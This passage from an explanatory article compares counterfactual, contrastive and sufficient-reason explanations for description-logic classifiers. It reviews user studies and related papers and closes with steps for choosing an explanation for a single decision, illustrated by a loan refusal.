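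The researchers then checked whether the explanations that the program ranked highest were the ones that participants found helpful. They report F1 scores, which the table compares with the score for simply selecting every explanation:

| Data | Ranking | Explanations | Found helpful | Selected | Selected and helpful | F1 | F1 of selecting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | either | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
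| Animals | nearest | 21 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Animals | average | 21 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.65 |

The ranking did no better than chance on Animals. Eight explanations drawn at random would include 3.8 helpful ones on average, and six would include 2.9. The perfect score on Family is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all four concepts involved the same choice between gender and relatives.

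Sieger and colleagues suspect that people prefer rare features because these are more characteristic of an individual than common ones such as gender or having legs. The average distance also favours rare features, so the poor result on Animals suggests that rarity is at most part of the reason. Another possible reason is that everyone already knows a sister is female, so they learn nothing new from the explanation.

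The survey's participants already knew what grandmothers and turtles are, and no one had to work out an unfamiliar classifier. They compared counterfactuals only with each other, and they rated helpfulness but did not predict any decisions. The survey therefore gives some evidence about which counterfactuals people like, but none that a counterfactual helps them understand more than the concept would.

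### Concepts with "or" and "not"

ELH can't express the concepts for which this kind of explanation would help most. Sieger and colleagues motivate their method with concepts of up to 1,000 symbols, but those came from learners that use "or" and "not", neither of which appears in ELTL's concepts.

With "or" available, the length of an explanation depends on the form of the concept and on the decision:

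| Conditions joined with | Decision | A sufficient reason lists | A counterfactual has to |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | yes | every condition | undo one condition |
| and | no | one failed condition | fulfil every failed condition |
| or | yes | one fulfilled condition | undo every fulfilled condition |
| or | no | every condition, as failed | fulfil one condition |

Counterfactuals are shortest in the first and last rows, but the survey covered only the first. The last row describes a rejection by a long union of descriptions. With SPaCEL's concept for Carcinogenesis, for example, a counterfactual only has to make the molecule fit one of those descriptions.

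The definition of an uncle shows the same effect on a small scale. These are the five people from the previous section, with the length of the sufficient reason for each decision:

| Person | Uncle? | Symbols in the reason | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | yes | 5 | He would not be an uncle if Anna were not his sister |
| Carl | yes | 7 | He would not be an uncle if he were not married to Dora |
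| Dora | no | 2 | She would be an uncle if she were male |
| Karl | no | 9 | He would be an uncle if he had a sibling with a child |
| Frank | no | 11 | He would be an uncle if he had a sibling with a child |

Frank benefits most from the counterfactual, and Dora benefits least.

Dora's case also shows why "not" complicates the method. Under the TBox, nobody male is female, so adding Male(Dora) contradicts the record that she is female. Ordinary abduction fails here because it requires new facts to be consistent with the old ones. Sieger and colleagues note that in ALC, a counterfactual may still exist if the program also removes the conflicting facts. They planned to extend their method to ALC and named "not" and "or" as the main difficulties.

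### Comparing two people

Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) cover ALC and handle such contradictions in *Can You Tell the Difference?*, a later paper on *contrastive explanations*. They ask a slightly different question, though: why one individual belongs to a concept and another does not. They mention concept learning as a use, since the two individuals could be a positive and a negative example.

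The paper's example is about job interviews. The rules require a journal publication and either funding or leadership of a research group. Alice got an interview and Bob did not. One program might give Alice's leadership of a group as the reason she got an interview, and another might give Bob's lack of funding as the reason he didn't. Both statements are correct, but they use different criteria, so Bob can't compare himself with Alice. A contrastive explanation applies the same pattern of facts to both people. Both have published, but only Alice's publication is in a journal and only she has funding.

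The same method can compare Ben with Karl, whose brother Leo has no children:

| Pattern | Ben | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Male(x) | Male(Ben) | Male(Karl) |
| hasSibling(x, y) | hasSibling(Ben, Anna) | hasSibling(Karl, Leo) |
| hasChild(y, z) | hasChild(Anna, Emil) | missing |

The first two rows list what the men have in common, and the last gives the difference. Both are men with a sibling, but only Ben's sibling has a child. Locality would have ruled out this explanation, because the missing fact is about Leo rather than Karl. When the program compares Ben with Dora, it gives Male(x) as the difference and separately reports the contradicting fact, Female(Dora), as a *conflict*.

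Adding the facts that a contrastive explanation lists as missing is guaranteed to make the rejected person a member, but removing the corresponding facts from the accepted person might not exclude him. If Ben's wife also had a sibling with a child, Ben would still be an uncle without Anna, even though the comparison with Karl mentions only her.

Koopmann and colleagues show that a program can keep the difference minimal with a polynomial number of calls to a reasoner. A difference is minimal if no other explanation needs only some of the same missing facts. Avoiding conflicts is much harder and can require exponentially many invented individuals. In tests on 81 knowledge bases, the differences averaged fewer than two facts. Each explanation took an average of 3 seconds for a small logic and 9 seconds for ALC with inverse roles, but the slowest took over eight minutes. These tests used random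 EL concepts of size five at most, so they provide little evidence about long learned concepts.

*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a quicker method. Its program finds a minimal set of statements that proves the accepted person's membership, replaces that person's name with the rejected person's, and checks which of the resulting facts are missing. On 41 knowledge bases, this took 0.4 seconds on average, and only 4 percent of the explanations caused a conflict. But the method keeps everyone else in the proof, so its explanation for Ben and Karl would be that Karl would be an uncle if Anna were his sister. This is correct but less natural than comparing Ben's siblings with Karl's.

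Mahmood and colleagues also define explanations that contrast two concepts, for example by showing why the program classified Bob as a theorist and not as an AI expert. Finding the smallest such explanation is harder. Even in EL, deciding whether one of a given size exists is NP-complete. Neither paper includes a test of its explanations on readers.

### Changes that nobody can make

Most of the counterfactuals in the family examples do not tell people what to do differently, although counterfactuals are often recommended for that reason. Sieger and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot usually change their gender or their relatives, and that the ranking used in the study does not take this into account. Participants liked the explanations about relatives best, but these are no more actionable than those about gender.

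One remedy is to label certain relations as unchangeable. Bellucci, Delestre and colleagues do this in a program for OWL, described in *Towards counterfactual explanations for ontologies*. The user assigns an individual to a new class, which usually contradicts other facts about that individual. The program deletes facts until the contradiction disappears, then tries putting them back with different values. It discards any result that changes a labelled relation, such as a person's race.

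However, Bellucci and colleagues warn against always discarding counterfactuals that alter traits a person cannot change. If changing only a defendant's race or sex would change a prediction, the defendant cannot act on that explanation, but it shows that the model discriminates and gives the defendant grounds for a complaint.

Their program is also slow, because it may have to combine the options for every fact. A fact with n possible values has n + 1 options, including deletion. With 52 kinds of topping, a pizza with two toppings has 53 · 53, or 2,809, combinations, and a pizza with ten toppings has more than 10¹⁷.

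Six experienced musicians tried the program on nine cases in which an image classifier had confused the features of an instrument. They found counterfactuals useful in general but found the ten suggestions per case overwhelming. Three cases exposed an error in the knowledge base. In the other six, 24 of the 34 votes for the best explanation went to the four lowest-ranked suggestions. The program ranked vague suggestions first, such as replacing brass "with another texture", but the musicians wanted specific changes.

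The musicians also misunderstood deletion. They took "remove the pedals" to mean that the instrument has no pedals. The program makes the open-world assumption, so the “removal” means only that it is unknown whether the instrument has pedals. A classifier that makes the closed-world assumption avoids this mismatch.

### Counterfactuals against plain explanations

The survey by Sieger and colleagues leaves open whether counterfactuals are better than other short explanations. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, compared three forms in early 2024, with 280 online participants and a neural network that predicts credit risk:

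- plain explanations: "because X, the prediction is P"
- counterfactuals: "if X had been different, the prediction would have changed from P to Q"
- complex counterfactuals, which add an "even if" clause about a change that would make no difference

About 75 percent of participants found the counterfactuals understandable, compared with about 70 percent for each of the other forms. Only about 40 percent found the plain explanations or the simple counterfactuals detailed enough, while more than half were satisfied with the detail in the complex ones. Plain explanations became easier to understand as they grew from one feature to three, but the number of features made little difference for counterfactuals, so a counterfactual with a single change is not obviously too short.

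The advantage of five percentage points is small, and it is a difference in ratings, since nobody had to predict a decision. The plain explanations also listed features that an approximate method identified as important. A sufficient reason from a description-logic concept is exact, so it might have done better.

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues measured understanding directly in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*. In their 2026 experiment, 64 non-experts explored counterfactuals for a classifier's predictions. One group could choose which features the program was allowed to change and how much weight each had. The program varied these settings at random for the second group and kept them fixed for the third. Objective understanding was the same in all three groups. People with fixed settings felt they understood the most, and people who chose their own settings reported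 the most mental effort and frustration.

Letting people mark the features they cannot change may still produce more useful advice, but these participants did not learn more about the classifier from it. Kölmel and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Bove and others on loan applications, in which people understood more after exploring several counterfactuals than after seeing one. The experiment had no group with plain explanations, so it does not show whether counterfactuals are the better choice.

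Results for one type of counterfactual may not apply to another. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that counterfactual explanations have no single definition, and that some types explain a whole class instead of one individual. "If he were not male" is an example, because it holds for every uncle. A reader learns something about the classifier from it, but not what distinguishes Ben from Carl.

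### Choosing an explanation

None of these studies compares a counterfactual with the full concept or with the part of it that a person fulfils. A choice between the three therefore has to rest mainly on what the reader needs and on the form of the concept:

1. **Find out what the reader wants to do.** Anyone who has to check or repair the classifier needs the full concept. Continue with the next steps for someone who wants to understand, contest or change a single decision.
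2. **Check the length.** If the concept is short, show all of it, along with the facts about the person. No experiment has established a limit, but ten symbols or so is a reasonable guess.
3. **If the answer was yes, show the fulfilled part.** Where the concept is a union, list every alternative that the person fulfils, since removing only one would not change the decision. Add a counterfactual if the person wants a different result.
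4. **If the answer was no, look for a single failed condition that guarantees the rejection.** "Not male" is enough for Dora. If there is none, as for Frank, use a counterfactual.
5. **Sort the counterfactuals by use.** For advice, keep only changes that the person can make. For correcting records, show the facts that could be wrong or missing. For a complaint about discrimination, include characteristics that nobody can change.
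6. **Test the result.** Make the proposed changes in a copy of the knowledge base and classify the person again. Check that the changes do not contradict the TBox.

The bank refuses a loan if at least one of three conditions holds. One client meets two of them: she has a short credit history with at least one bad trade, and she has five bad trades in total. The concept describes refusals, so the answer for her is yes, and step 3 calls for both conditions. If two of the five trades are recording errors, a counterfactual that would get her the loan has to combine correcting the errors, which brings the total below four, with waiting until her credit history is long enough. If she only wants to check her records, the dates and amounts of the five trades are more useful to her than any counterfactual.
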